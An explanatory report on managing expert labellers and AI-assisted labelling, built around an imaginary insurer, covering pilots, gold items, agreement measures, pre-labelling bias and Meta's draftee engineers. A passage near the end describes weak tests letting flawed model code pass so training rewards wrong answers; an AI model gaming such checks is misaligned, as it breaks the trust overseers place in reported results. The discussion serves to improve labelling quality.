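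Small changes in wording also mattered to these teams. When the aim was to miss as few cases as possible, a radiology specialist preferred asking "Can [condition] be ruled out?" to asking how confident the labeller was that the condition might be present. Another guideline told labellers to imagine that the images came from a clinic in a region where the disease was fairly common, because the team had added extra examples of a rare disease. A doctor who didn't know this might feel that they were finding too many cases and become reluctant to report more. The insurer should give assessors a similar warning if it fills a batch with suspicious claims.

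### Piloting until the disagreements make sense

On one pathology project, half the labellers understood a question one way and half another, and a manager said that "at least half of our data set was useless". To catch such misunderstandings, the Google teams now pilot guidelines on a small group before using them widely.

Klie and colleagues advise filling a pilot with difficult cases. The people who wrote the guideline can test it first, but ordinary labellers must test it too, because the writers fill gaps in the text with what they already know. At the insurer, two assessors from each office might separately label 100 claims, then meet to discuss the ones they disagreed on, each explaining which fact decided their label. If they saw the same fact but weighed it differently, the guideline needs a clearer rule. If one of them didn't see it, the labelling screen may need changing.

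A manager on the dermatology team described repeating this process until Krippendorff's alpha reached a set threshold. That is sensible, but a team that keeps testing on small samples may eventually pass by luck. Suppose two assessors have a true kappa of about 0.6. On 100 claims like those in the earlier example, they will score 0.7 or higher by chance about one time in five. If they test up to four versions of a guideline and the changes make no difference, they have nearly a 60% chance of reaching 0.7 at least once. The insurer should therefore confirm a pass on a larger set of new claims. Freeman and colleagues also warn that pilots often contain only dozens of examples, which are unlikely to represent the wider patient population.

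Pilots also give labellers a chance to object to the question itself. On one team, doctors had to mark a condition "present" or "absent" but were uncomfortable doing so from a single image. The team replaced the two answers with a scale that included "none", "low", "high" and "likely".

### Training experts as labellers

Experts may need training in labelling because they are confident in their own judgement. An eye specialist told Freeman and colleagues that the best performer on one project was an optometrist, not a glaucoma specialist, and that people outside the specialty tended to follow the guideline while specialists relied on their instincts. Companies may be tempted to skip training for people with professional qualifications. Klie and colleagues found that 18% of the papers they reviewed mentioned training labellers, and only one of those mentioned training experts.

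All the Google teams had labellers work through a small set of cases with known answers, and immediately showed them their mistakes with explanations. Some teams also gave a short quiz to check that people had read the guideline. People repeated these tests until they scored 100%. This is good teaching, but a perfect score on a repeated test may show only that someone remembers the answers. The insurer should therefore test assessors on new claims before they start real work.

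*When Reviews Disagree* (Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that trained six doctoral students in machine learning to find contradictions between two reviews of the same scientific paper and grade how serious each one was. To make an answer key, two experts labelled 75 pairs of reviews separately, then settled their differences. Each student labelled 25 pairs, went through the mistakes with the experts and received individual advice, while the researchers improved the guideline. Two more rounds followed with new pairs. From the third round onwards, most students matched the experts on at least 70% of the contradictions. A match required both the right passages and the right grade.

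The students probably improved because of the training, but the study can't show how much the training helped, because there was no untrained group for comparison and the guideline changed during the training. The programme was also time-consuming. Students spent an average of 30 to 40 minutes on each pair, so the first round alone would have taken each of them 12 to 17 hours.

Some disagreement remained after the training. The final kappa for the grades was 0.64 overall, but it varied by grade. It was 0.81 for pairs of statements that didn't conflict, 0.72 for strong contradictions and only 0.47 for mild ones. Most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. Assessors who grade letters from 1 to 5 will probably also agree least about the middle grades, so the insurer should calculate agreement separately for each grade before it orders more training for everyone.

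### How many people should label the same claim?

Managers can compare assessors only on claims that several of them have labelled, but having three assessors label the same claim leaves two other claims unlabelled.

In *Capturing Requirements for a Data Annotation Tool for Intensive Care*, Wac, Santos Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) planned labelling software for hospitals. They asked seven doctors to mark, on printed records of intensive-care patients, the periods when a patient was coming off a ventilator. They argue that several doctors must label the same patients to correct for each doctor's bias, but that this overlap reduces the number of patients covered because doctors have little time. They recommend software that lets managers adjust the overlap and records who made each label. They didn't measure the trade-off, so their study doesn't show how much overlap is best.

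With 1,000 labels to spend, the choice looks like this:

| Claims labelled by three assessors | Labels left for other claims | Different claims labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 700 | 800 |
| 200 | 400 | 600 |
| 300 | 100 | 400 |

Triple-labelling 100 claims uses 300 labels, or one or two for each of the 200 assessors. That gives the company a rough estimate of its overall agreement but almost no information about individuals. It needs a larger batch to learn about them. If every assessor labels 100 claims, the labelling manager could make up each set as follows:

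| Claims in each set | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| New claims that nobody else labels | 75 | Nothing; they add to the training data |
| New claims shared with two assessors from other offices | 15 | Agreement between people and offices |
| Gold items | 5 | Accuracy |
| Claims the assessor labelled a month ago | 5 | Consistency |

The 200 assessors produce 20,000 labels and cover 16,000 new claims, so the checks take up a fifth of the work. More overlap makes sense just after a guideline changes, and for claims that will be used to test the model. Less overlap is enough once agreement has been steady for several batches.

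The manager also has to decide which claims are worth an expert's time. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team led by Thomson Reuters adapted an openly available language model for legal, tax and news work. The team directed experts to material that the existing training data covered thinly. For the insurer, this could mean collecting more labels on subsidence and fewer on burst pipes. The adapted model averaged 78.5 across the team's tests, compared with 73.0 for the original, but the team also changed many other parts of the training, so these scores don't show how much the experts contributed.

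### What gold items can and can't reveal

A gold item looks like any other claim, but the company already has a trusted answer to it. The margin of error for an assessor's accuracy, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

**1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of gold items)**

For an assessor who is right 90% of the time, 50 gold items measure accuracy to within about 8 percentage points, and 400 measure it to within about 3. With five gold items per batch, it takes 10 batches to reach 50 and 80 to reach 400. Gold items can expose very poor work fairly soon, but ranking assessors by their scores would mostly reflect luck. Even if all 200 assessors were exactly 90% accurate, about five of them would score 80% or less on 50 gold items. A low score is a reason to look at an assessor's claims, but it isn't enough on its own to show that their work is poor.

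One of the Google teams caught a labeller who was much faster than everybody else. The labeller's overall accuracy on gold items wasn't much lower than other people's, but they had found almost none of the diseased cases. Most images were healthy, so marking nearly everything healthy produced a respectable score. The team removed the labeller from the project and deleted their labels.

The same trick would work at the insurer. If five of 50 gold claims should be referred, an assessor who clicks "pay" without opening the files scores 90%. The manager should report separately the share of bad claims the assessor refers and the share of sound claims they pay. The gold set should also contain a higher proportion of bad claims than an ordinary workload. With 25 of each, clicking "pay" every time scores 50%.

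The repeated claims help to explain a low score. Suppose an assessor scores 80% on gold items. If the mistakes are random, the assessor will repeat an earlier answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so a rate near 68% suggests haste or guessing. If the rate is 98%, the assessor probably has a settled view that differs from the answer key, and the manager should ask what it is.

Only one of the four Google teams mixed hidden gold items into its regular work. The others mainly cited the difficulty and cost of preparing the answers as their reasons for not doing so. Freeman and colleagues point out that those teams may also have had careless labellers and never noticed. The insurer can keep the cost down by using claims that investigators have already examined thoroughly, as long as it includes some that hadn't looked suspicious.

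### Settling disputes and auditing the rest

Assessors should be able to send a claim to the panel when they are unsure, and the software should send the panel any shared claim on which assessors disagree. If 200 of the 1,000 shared claims in a batch go to the panel, and three members each spend ten minutes on every claim, the panel needs 100 working hours. The panel members label each claim separately before they discuss it, then write down the answer and their reason for it.

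The panel never sees mistakes on claims that only one assessor labelled, or on which everyone made the same mistake. Finding these requires an audit of a random sample of all finished labels. Klie and colleagues found that 18% of the papers reported an error rate, and that the typical sample was 200 items. None of the papers justified its sample size. If 5% of labels are wrong, a sample of 200 measures the error rate to within about 3 percentage points. Klie and colleagues suggest a minimum of 500, which would measure it to within about 2.

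### Noticing when the standard moves

Labels drift when people label similar items differently over time. Klie and colleagues list tiredness, carelessness, guideline changes and learning through practice among the causes. Practice may improve later labels, but a model trained on all the labels still learns from two standards. Kumar and colleagues capped labelling at six hours a day to limit fatigue, but didn't test whether the cap helped.

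A rising referral rate may mean that assessors have become stricter or that more of the incoming claims are suspicious. To tell which, the analyst can keep a fixed set of old claims and have a random group of assessors label some of them each month. Suppose the referral rate on new claims rises from 15% to 20% in six months. If assessors still refer 15% of the fixed set, the claims have changed, but if they now refer 20% of it, the assessors have become stricter. The set should be large enough that nobody sees the same claim often enough to remember it.

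Good records save a great deal of work when the standard is changed deliberately. For each label, the insurer should store the assessor, office, date, guideline version, screen version, what the assessor could see, and any machine suggestion shown. It should also keep the first answer when someone changes it. The doctors whom Wac and colleagues watched often rechecked their marks against the data, and sometimes crossed them out and made new ones.

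Suppose the insurer discovers that version 2 of its guideline contained bad advice about handwritten receipts. Assessors have labelled 16,000 claims under that version, and 1,600 of them have handwritten receipts. Relabelling those claims takes about 270 hours at ten minutes each. Without a record of the versions, the company might have to relabel everything, which would take about 2,700 hours.

### What teams do, and what anyone has measured

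Most methods for supervising labellers are based on experience and advice. Klie and colleagues call these methods good practice because respected books recommend them or many teams use them, but acknowledge that few studies have thoroughly measured their effects.

| Practice | Papers that mention it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot study | 22% | The Google teams' accounts of problems they found |
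| Training | 18% | An earlier review linked more intensive training to higher agreement; the peer-review study had no comparison group |
| Gold items | 9% | One Google team caught a careless labeller |
| Feedback to individual labellers | 8% | The peer-review study combined it with training and a new guideline |
| Measuring agreement | 52% | Can show inconsistency, but not errors that everybody shares |

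The earlier review, Bayerl and Paul's 2011 analysis of results from many studies, is the best evidence here that supervision changes how people label. It measured how much labellers agreed, so it doesn't show whether supervision made their labels more accurate.

These percentages may be too low, because many teams may have run pilots or trained people without mentioning it. But the survey covered popular datasets from leading conferences, so the average dataset may well receive less care. Klie and colleagues rated the quality management in about 30% of the papers as subpar. One of them made all these judgements alone, checking them several times, so agreement between raters could not be calculated.

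The insurer has enough assessors to produce better evidence itself. It could give a random half of them the full training and the other half only the guideline, then compare the two groups' accuracy on claims that investigators have checked. The second group can have the full training afterwards.

### Does calibration only enforce head office's view?

Suppose a Bristol assessor telephones a plumber, confirms that a handwritten receipt is genuine and clicks "pay". Head office's gold answer is "refer", so the assessor loses a point. After a few such corrections, the assessor stops making phone calls. Agreement rises in all five offices, and the labels come to reflect head office's opinion, including its mistakes. The optometrist who outperformed the glaucoma specialists may be an example, because a test based on a guideline favours people who follow it.

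This objection is right about what gold items measure, but abandoning them would leave customers' treatment dependent on which office opened the file. Some questions are also properly head office's to decide, such as how much the company will spend on investigations. Whether handwritten receipts are a sign of fraud is a question of fact, and head office's opinion should give way to what investigators find. The company therefore has to know which kind of question each gold item tests, and assessors need a way to contest the answer:

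1. Each gold answer comes with a reason and a source, which may be an investigation, a company rule or the opinion of several experts. Assessors see these after they have answered.
2. An assessor who disagrees clicks "contest" and explains why. The item stops counting towards anyone's score until the panel has ruled on it.
3. Three assessors from other offices label the claim without seeing the gold answer or the name of the person contesting it. They then read both arguments and decide. Nobody who wrote the answer takes part.
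4. The panel can keep the answer, change it or rule that competent assessors may differ. In the last case, the item leaves the gold set and the company keeps the full range of labels.
5. The company corrects everybody's scores and publishes the ruling. If the ruling changes a rule, the guideline gets a new version number.

Some people won't want to challenge their employer, so the software should also refer suspicious gold items to the panel. If 12 of 30 assessors get an item "wrong", when three would be normal, either the claim is unusually difficult or the gold answer is mistaken.

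This suggested procedure is untested, and the panel may still share head office's habits. In the Bristol case, three colleagues who also distrust handwritten receipts might uphold the wrong answer. The company should have an investigator check some of the claims where an assessor's appeal fails.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to how risky they are. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text of the rules on data for high-risk systems. Developers who train such systems must manage their training, validation and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose, and the article names annotation and labelling as part of this work. Their practices must also cover:

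- the assumptions they make about what the data measure;
- possible biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's output affects its future input;
- suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases;
- gaps in the data that stand in the way of compliance, and how to deal with them.

The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The Commission's summary at the top of the page omits that qualification and requires data "free of errors", a standard no large set of expert labels could meet. The data must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires.

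Article 10 doesn't specify a kappa score, a number of labellers or a share of items that more than one person must label. Official technical standards may eventually add detail, and a system that meets them counts as complying with the corresponding rules. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), one standard on quality management for AI providers came out in October 2026, and the others for high-risk systems were still in development. A separate part of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires technical documentation to describe labelling procedures where relevant. A company that has kept its guideline versions and audit results would already have much of that material.

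These requirements do not apply yet because a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

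The imaginary insurer may never have to comply with the Act. Its offices in Leeds and Bristol are outside the EU, so the Act would matter mainly if the insurer offered the system in the EU or used the results there. The original 2024 Act also lists insurance as a high-risk use only for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health cover. A model that sorts household claims doesn't obviously fit that description, but the company should ask a lawyer before relying on this reading.

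## How much of the labelling can be handed to AI?

Pilots, gold items and audits all take up experts' time, so companies have good reason to let software do some of the labelling. Experts and software can divide the work in at least four ways:

| Division of labour | What experts do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Software labels in bulk by experts' rules | Write and test the rules | One bad rule mislabels thousands of items in the same way |
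| A model chooses which items experts see | Label the chosen items | The labelled items no longer resemble the whole workload |
| A model suggests a label for each item (pre-labelling) | Accept or correct it | Experts accept the model's mistakes |
| A model labels everything alone | Audit a sample | Mistakes that the audit misses go straight into training |

### Rules that label in bulk

The insurer's assessors could write rules such as "if the policy is under a month old and the only receipt is handwritten, refer" and "if a surveyor has confirmed the damage, pay". A program then applies every rule to 100,000 old claims. Because the rules conflict on some claims, the program weights them by their estimated reliability, much as the Dawid-Skene method weights people. Engineers train a classifier on the combined labels, and it can also label the claims that no rule covers.

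Google described a system of this kind, Snorkel DryBell, in 2019. Its rules could use resources the company already had, such as older models. Google reported that the resulting classifiers were about as good as ones trained on tens of thousands of hand-labelled examples.

A rule makes the same mistake every time. If the receipt rule matches 5,000 claims and is wrong about 30% of them, it adds 1,500 needless referrals to the training data. A second rule that also depends on the receipt will make the first look reliable, just as colleagues who share a habit make each other look reliable. Assessors can catch this by labelling a random sample of 100 matching claims, which takes about 17 hours at ten minutes each.

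Language models have made such rules easier to write, because they can follow a guideline written in ordinary prose. But the guideline still has to specify how to handle difficult cases, which experts usually discover by labelling.

### What more labels are worth

Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, measured how much a model improves with more labels. Students had sorted pictures from webcams around Mount Fuji into four classes by how visible the mountain was. The researchers trained models on random samples of these labels, five times for each sample size, and tested them all on the same 3,720 pictures.

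| Labels | Average accuracy | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 703 | 61.2% | – |
| 1,405 | 65.0% | 3.8 |
| 3,513 | 68.2% | 3.2 |
| 7,025 | 70.2% | 2.0 |
| 14,049 | 71.0% | 0.8 |

The last 7,000 or so labels added less than one point. The students labelled about 440 pictures an hour, so this wasted little time. Assessors would need nearly 1,200 hours to label about 7,000 insurance claims.

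Noise may partly explain why the curve flattens. When two students labelled the same picture, they chose the same class 58% of the time. Most of the test labels came from a single student, so even a perfect model would have scored well below 100%. In that situation, clearer class definitions might help more than another thousand labels.

The insurer's curve will have a different shape, but the insurer can plot it by training models on 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of its labels and testing each model on the same claims. If the second half of the labels barely improves the model, the assessors' time is better used elsewhere.

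### Letting a model choose the items

Active selection, which engineers usually call active learning, tries to get more out of each label:

1. Experts label a small random batch, and engineers train a first model on it.
2. The model estimates the probability of "refer" for every unlabelled claim.
3. Software sends experts the claims with estimates closest to 50%.
4. Engineers retrain the model with the new labels and repeat the process.

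Labelling the claims the model is uncertain about should improve the model more than labelling other claims, but the labelled claims then stop representing the work as a whole. Suppose that 1,500 of 10,000 claims deserve referral. The model is uncertain about 1,000 claims, of which 450 deserve referral. It gets 55% of these 1,000 right and 97% of the other 9,000. Anyone who looks only at the selected claims will conclude that 45% of all claims deserve referral and that the model is right 55% of the time. The true figures are 15% and 93%. The insurer therefore needs a separate random sample to test the model and estimate what share of claims deserve referral.

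The selected claims are also likely to take the longest to label and to cause the most disagreement among assessors. Experts never see the types of fraud that the model confidently misses, which is also a problem when a model chooses claims for investigation.

The benefit of active selection can also be small. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to find hostility towards immigrants in comments on the TikTok accounts of German political parties. They compared four methods of active selection with random sampling, using up to 530 labels, and none was reliably better. Choosing the comments the classifier was least sure about gave better results for all four classifiers trained with human labels, but by only 0.2 to 2.6 points on a 100-point accuracy scale. A language model had already removed comments that weren't about immigration,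 which probably reduced the possible gain from active selection. Active selection might help more at the insurer if suspicious claims are rare and nobody has filtered the files.

### Asking experts about cases that divide the models

An expert's answer is more useful if it improves the guideline, because it then affects every similar item. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) tested this on transcripts of online maths lessons. Two education experts had spent six months labelling what tutors were doing in each remark, and could choose from 29 labels or choose none. As they worked, they revised their codebook, the guideline that defines the labels.

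The researchers went back to the first version of the codebook and had six language models from different companies use it to label 6,595 new remarks. They measured how much the models disagreed about each remark with this formula, where *p* is the share of models that chose a particular label and *n* is the number of models:

**disagreement = −(sum of *p* × log₂ *p* over all the labels chosen) / log₂ *n***

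With six models, the score is 0 if they all agree, 0.39 if they split three against three and 1 if they all choose different labels. The two experts then helped to resolve the disputed cases in three ways:

- **Checking changes:** A language model proposed changes to the codebook, and the experts accepted, rejected or edited them.
- **Answering questions:** A language model wrote questions about where one label ends and another begins. The experts answered them without seeing the transcripts.
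- **Labelling with reasons:** Each expert labelled 60 disputed remarks and explained every choice, without seeing the models' answers.

In the second and third methods, a language model revised the codebook using what the experts had written. The six models then used each codebook to label 4,032 other remarks, and the researchers compared the combined results with the experts' labels.

| Codebook | Time each expert spent | Accuracy |
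|---|---|---|
| First version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by AI alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts checked AI's changes | 53 minutes | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | About 300 hours on the whole project | 57.8% |

Checking the AI's changes achieved almost nothing. He et al. suggest that when a remark falls between two labels, a model can only guess which one the experts would choose.

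The experts had already finished the six months of work when they did the three hours, so they knew the difficult cases well, and the table doesn't show that three hours can replace six months. They also tried labelling with reasons only after practising with the other two methods. The test may have been unfair to their final codebook, because they didn't update settled labels when they changed the rules. Even with the best codebook, the models mislabelled about a third of the remarks.

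Selecting cases by disagreement also misses mistakes that all the models make. With the first codebook, the ten labels with the least disagreement still had an average F1 score of 0.66, where 1 is perfect. So the insurer should ask assessors to label and explain some claims the models agree on, as well as the ones they disagree on.

### Correcting the AI's labels

With pre-labelling, assessors see the AI's suggestion for every claim and accept or change it. Imagine that the AI is right about 900 of 1,000 claims. The assessors fix 40% of its 100 errors, but they also spoil 2% of its 900 correct labels:

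**100 − 40 + 18 = 78 wrong labels, or 7.8%**

The review reduces the error rate from 10% to 7.8%, and the AI made 60 of the 78 remaining errors. One likely reason assessors miss so many is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

If the AI improves, the same review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose the AI labels 970 of 1,000 claims correctly, and the assessors fix the same percentage of wrong labels and spoil the same percentage of correct ones as before. They fix 12 of the 30 errors but spoil about 19 correct labels, which leaves about 37 errors, seven more than without review. At these percentages, review helps only if the AI is wrong more than 4.8% of the time. In practice the percentages would probably change, since people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one.

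Pre-labelling also makes agreement between assessors misleading. The table compares assessors who work alone with assessors who review the same suggestions from the AI that is right 90% of the time. Each assessor has the same error rate in both cases, and nobody sees a colleague's answer.

| | Working alone | Reviewing AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor is wrong | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Two assessors agree | 85.6% | 91.7% |
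| Two assessors are both wrong | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| The majority of three is wrong | 1.7% | 6.6% |

Agreement rises because the assessors now tend to make the AI's mistakes instead of their own. Voting barely helps. Even a very large panel would be wrong 10% of the time, because most of its members would accept each of the AI's errors.

Testing the AI against the reviewed labels also overstates its accuracy. The assessors leave 942 of its 1,000 suggestions unchanged, so the test gives an accuracy of 94% when the true figure is 90%.

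*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people made more than 7,000 judgements on questions with several reasonable answers. Crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them, which changed how common each label was. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster, so a company that uses AI suggestions to save time should check whether labelling is faster with them.

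### Which reviewers miss the AI's mistakes?

In the largest experiment here, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 American crowdworkers checked greenhouse gas figures in ten tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggested figures themselves and put mistakes in some of them.

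They varied three things at random:

- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- People who flagged a mistake either had to type the correct figure or didn't.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers then measured how people handled the other seven suggestions, four of which were wrong. Neither the early suggestions nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. People who had to type the correct figure flagged fewer suggestions, so they missed more real mistakes but also rejected fewer correct figures. They were 68% accurate overall, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics and the time they spent. The extra typing therefore affected the kind of errors people made more than the number. That could still matter to the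 insurer, because a missed fraud costs it more than a needless referral.

The type of mistake mattered much more. People caught 82% of mistyped or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. One correct suggestion depended on a technical distinction that most people didn't know, and only 21% accepted it.

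Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI and automation a week before the task, those with more favourable views of AI missed more of its errors and were less accurate. The sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed about as well as the AI enthusiasts. People aged 35 and over missed fewer errors than younger ones. Researchers can't assign attitudes or ages at random, so other differences between the participants may explain these results.

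The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't tell whether the AI made anyone less accurate. Experts would also know the rules better than crowdworkers. But the results suggest which items need an expert. Beck describes a related project in which non-experts checked figures that a language model had taken from company reports, which left experts much less to do. Non-experts can probably catch a misread number, but errors that depend on a rule should go to someone who knows it.

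### Leaving the labelling to AI

The TikTok study also tested having a model do all the labelling. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments. The researchers used 3,800 of these for training and kept the other 1,200, which had several human labels each, to choose training settings and test the classifiers. GPT-5.2, a language model from late 2025, labelled nearly 26,000 comments for $28, while the 3,800 human training labels cost $316.

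The table shows macro-F1 scores for four small classifiers. Macro-F1 averages a classifier's F1 for hostile comments and its F1 for the rest, so the rarer class counts as much as the other.

| Classifier | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 AI labels | 24,774 AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
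| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |

With equal numbers of labels, the AI labels were clearly better than the human labels for one classifier and about as good for the other three. The larger set of AI labels was better than the human labels for three of the four.

This worked well only after the researchers split the task into two questions, asking whether a comment mentions immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. When they asked GPT-5.2 a single question, it labelled 30% of the comments hostile rather than 22%. The crowdworkers had needed the same change because their agreement on a single question was very poor (a kappa of 0.175).

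Many of the AI's individual labels were still doubtful. Crowdworkers confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 had called hostile. On comments about border control, the share GPT-5.2 called hostile was 49 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers' share. An expert who labelled 120 comments without seeing the crowdworkers' answers agreed with their majority on 88% of them, so the human labels were a reasonable but imperfect standard.

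Mistakes by classifiers trained on AI labels may also be harder to find. Classifiers trained on human labels made between 2% and 14% of their errors with confidence above 90%, compared with between 11% and 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels. A company that sends only low-confidence cases to experts would therefore miss more of the errors.

An audit of AI labels should start with a random sample, as an audit of assessors' labels does. But if only 2% of claims concern subsidence, a sample of 500 will contain about ten of them, so the insurer should check extra claims of each rare type. The auditors also need to choose their own label before they see the AI's. If they reviewed the AI's labels instead, and behaved like the assessors in the pre-labelling example, they would change 58 labels in every 1,000 and conclude that the error rate was 5.8%.

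The insurer could save more with AI labels than the TikTok researchers did, because assessors' time costs far more than crowdworkers'. But it also risks losing more, because an assessor can phone the plumber and an AI that sees only the claim file can't, whereas everyone in the TikTok study judged the comments from the text alone.

### Labellers who secretly use chatbots

A company may hand over more of the labelling to AI than it realises. *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets* describes a 2023 study in which researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, paid 44 crowdworkers to summarise medical research. Using keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's writing, the researchers estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study was small and its task suits chatbots particularly well, so the estimate is weak evidence of how many labellers use them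 now.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, reports that contractors who rate and improve OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for using AI to do this work. One contractor said this happens "all the time", and another admitted doing it. Two of the contractors worked through Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts forbid using language models and that it removes anyone it catches. The contractors spoke anonymously, and the report gives no overall rate of AI use.

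OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom check the others' work. An internal document tells these reviewers not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Instead they look for repetitive words, certain punctuation habits and suspiciously fast work. The document also tells them not to explain their suspicions to the contractor, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Withholding the reasons may help to catch people, but it also makes it hard for a wrongly accused contractor to respond.

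When assessors only click "pay" or "refer", there is no writing style to reveal chatbot use, but the insurer could run popular chatbots on its gold items and look for assessors who repeat the chatbots' mistakes. If a chatbot gets 20 items wrong and a typical assessor makes the same mistake on five of them, someone who makes it on 17 may be copying the answers. They may also have learned the same bad rule, so a manager should ask before accusing anyone. The insurer could also provide an approved assistant that records every suggestion it shows. Assessors would then have less reason to paste customers' files into a chatbot on their phones, and engineers would know which labels the AI had influenced.

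### Keeping some judgements independent

| Safeguard | What the company gets | What it costs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind first judgement: the assessor chooses a label before seeing the AI's | An independent label for every item | Most of the time that pre-labelling was meant to save | Assessors rush the first answer because they know help is coming |
| Planted errors: some suggestions are deliberately wrong | An estimate of how many mistakes assessors catch | Time spent on false suggestions | Easy planted errors make assessors look too careful |
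| A sample labelled without AI | A measure of how suggestions change the labels | Full expert time on the sample | Nothing protects the other items |

Having experts judge each claim before they see the AI's answer offers the most protection, but it is usually too expensive to do for every claim. It makes most sense for audits, disputed claims and the claims used to test a model. The experts in the tutoring study gave their most useful help without seeing the models' answers, although that method differed from the others in several ways.

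Planting errors among the AI's suggestions is cheaper. Beck and colleagues suggest that future research spread such errors through a task. If each of the 200 assessors sees five, the insurer can use the 1,000 results to estimate how often assessors catch mistakes overall, to within a few percentage points, but five results are too few to judge any one assessor. The planted errors should also resemble the AI's real ones. In the emissions experiment, people caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors that depended on the rules, so a test with only mistyped figures would have overstated how well they catch errors. The insurer could reuse real mistakes that investigators have found, and its software must keep the planted suggestions out of the training data.

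For the sample without AI, software could hide the suggestion on a random 5% of claims. If assessors refer 15% of those claims but only 11% of the others, the suggestions are making them more lenient. Investigators would have to examine some claims from both groups to tell which rate is closer to the truth. Independent labels also contain errors, so they can make a model look worse than it is. For example, if an AI is right on 90% of claims, assessors are right on 92%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they would agree on only about 84%.

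## What happens when a company makes labelling its employees' job?

Even when AI produces most of the labels, experts have to write the rules, audit samples and judge the hard cases. A company can hire outside specialists for this or reassign its own staff. In 2026 Meta reassigned thousands of its engineers, and within three months its chief executive was admitting mistakes.

### Meta's draftees

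In March 2026 Meta set up a unit called Applied AI to support the researchers who build its models. WIRED's *‘Tell Him He’s a Piece of Shit’* (2026) puts its size at about 6,500 engineers and product managers, while *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) puts it at roughly 7,000.

According to IT之家's *强制抽调员工组建AI团队，Meta内部怨声载道* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, many of the employees learned of their transfer from an unexpected email and had to accept it or leave the company. They started calling themselves draftees. The shock was greater because Meta's engineers had traditionally chosen their own teams.

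Meta explained in an internal notice that its models were still worse than people at technical work such as programming. According to IT之家's summary of a leaked recording of a meeting in May, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, preferred employees to contractors because he thought the average Meta employee was far more capable. He also pointed to the experience of Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had previously run the labelling company Scale AI. Maher Saba, the head of Applied AI, later told staff that Meta had an advantage over other AI companies in "our scale and our people's expertise".

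The argument is partly reasonable, since someone who can't program can't judge a program. But general ability isn't the same as skill at labelling, as the optometrist who outperformed Google's glaucoma specialists showed. Zuckerberg's comparison also leaves out whether people want to do the work.

### How an engineer builds a training task

Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers called The Pragmatic Engineer, described the work in June 2026 after talking to people in the unit. A typical task has four steps:

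1. The engineer thinks of a programming job for an AI to do.
2. The engineer writes tests, which are small programs that check whether the AI's code works.
3. The engineer packs everything into a container, a bundle of software that runs in the same way on any computer.
4. AI models attempt the job, and the engineer reads their code and gives feedback on it.

Some tasks were simpler, such as creating a website and judging whether it looked good. One of WIRED's interviewees wrote puzzles to test how reliably models from Meta and other companies could solve them.

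The tests serve as the label because they determine which answers count as correct. Suppose the job is to write a program that removes repeated names from a customer list, and the engineer tests it on "Ali, Ali, Bea". A program that compares each name only with the one before it will pass, although it would fail on "Ali, Bea, Ali". If 30 of a model's 100 attempts are correct and another 20 have this flaw, all 50 pass the test. Training then makes all 50 more likely, although 40% of them are wrong.

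A careful engineer would add the second list. Doing so takes skill, which supports Zuckerberg's case for using engineers, but it also takes patience. Orosz says the work is difficult but soon becomes repetitive, and most of the engineers he spoke to found it hard to stay motivated. One enjoyed it and kept it interesting by using different technologies and setting harder challenges.

### What share of each team moved?

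In June, Orosz wrote that Meta had moved 30% to 50% of the engineers on its core teams into labelling. *The Pulse* (2026), a September issue of the same newsletter, puts the figure at 20% to 30% for infrastructure and product teams. Both figures come from one journalist's reporting, not from Meta.

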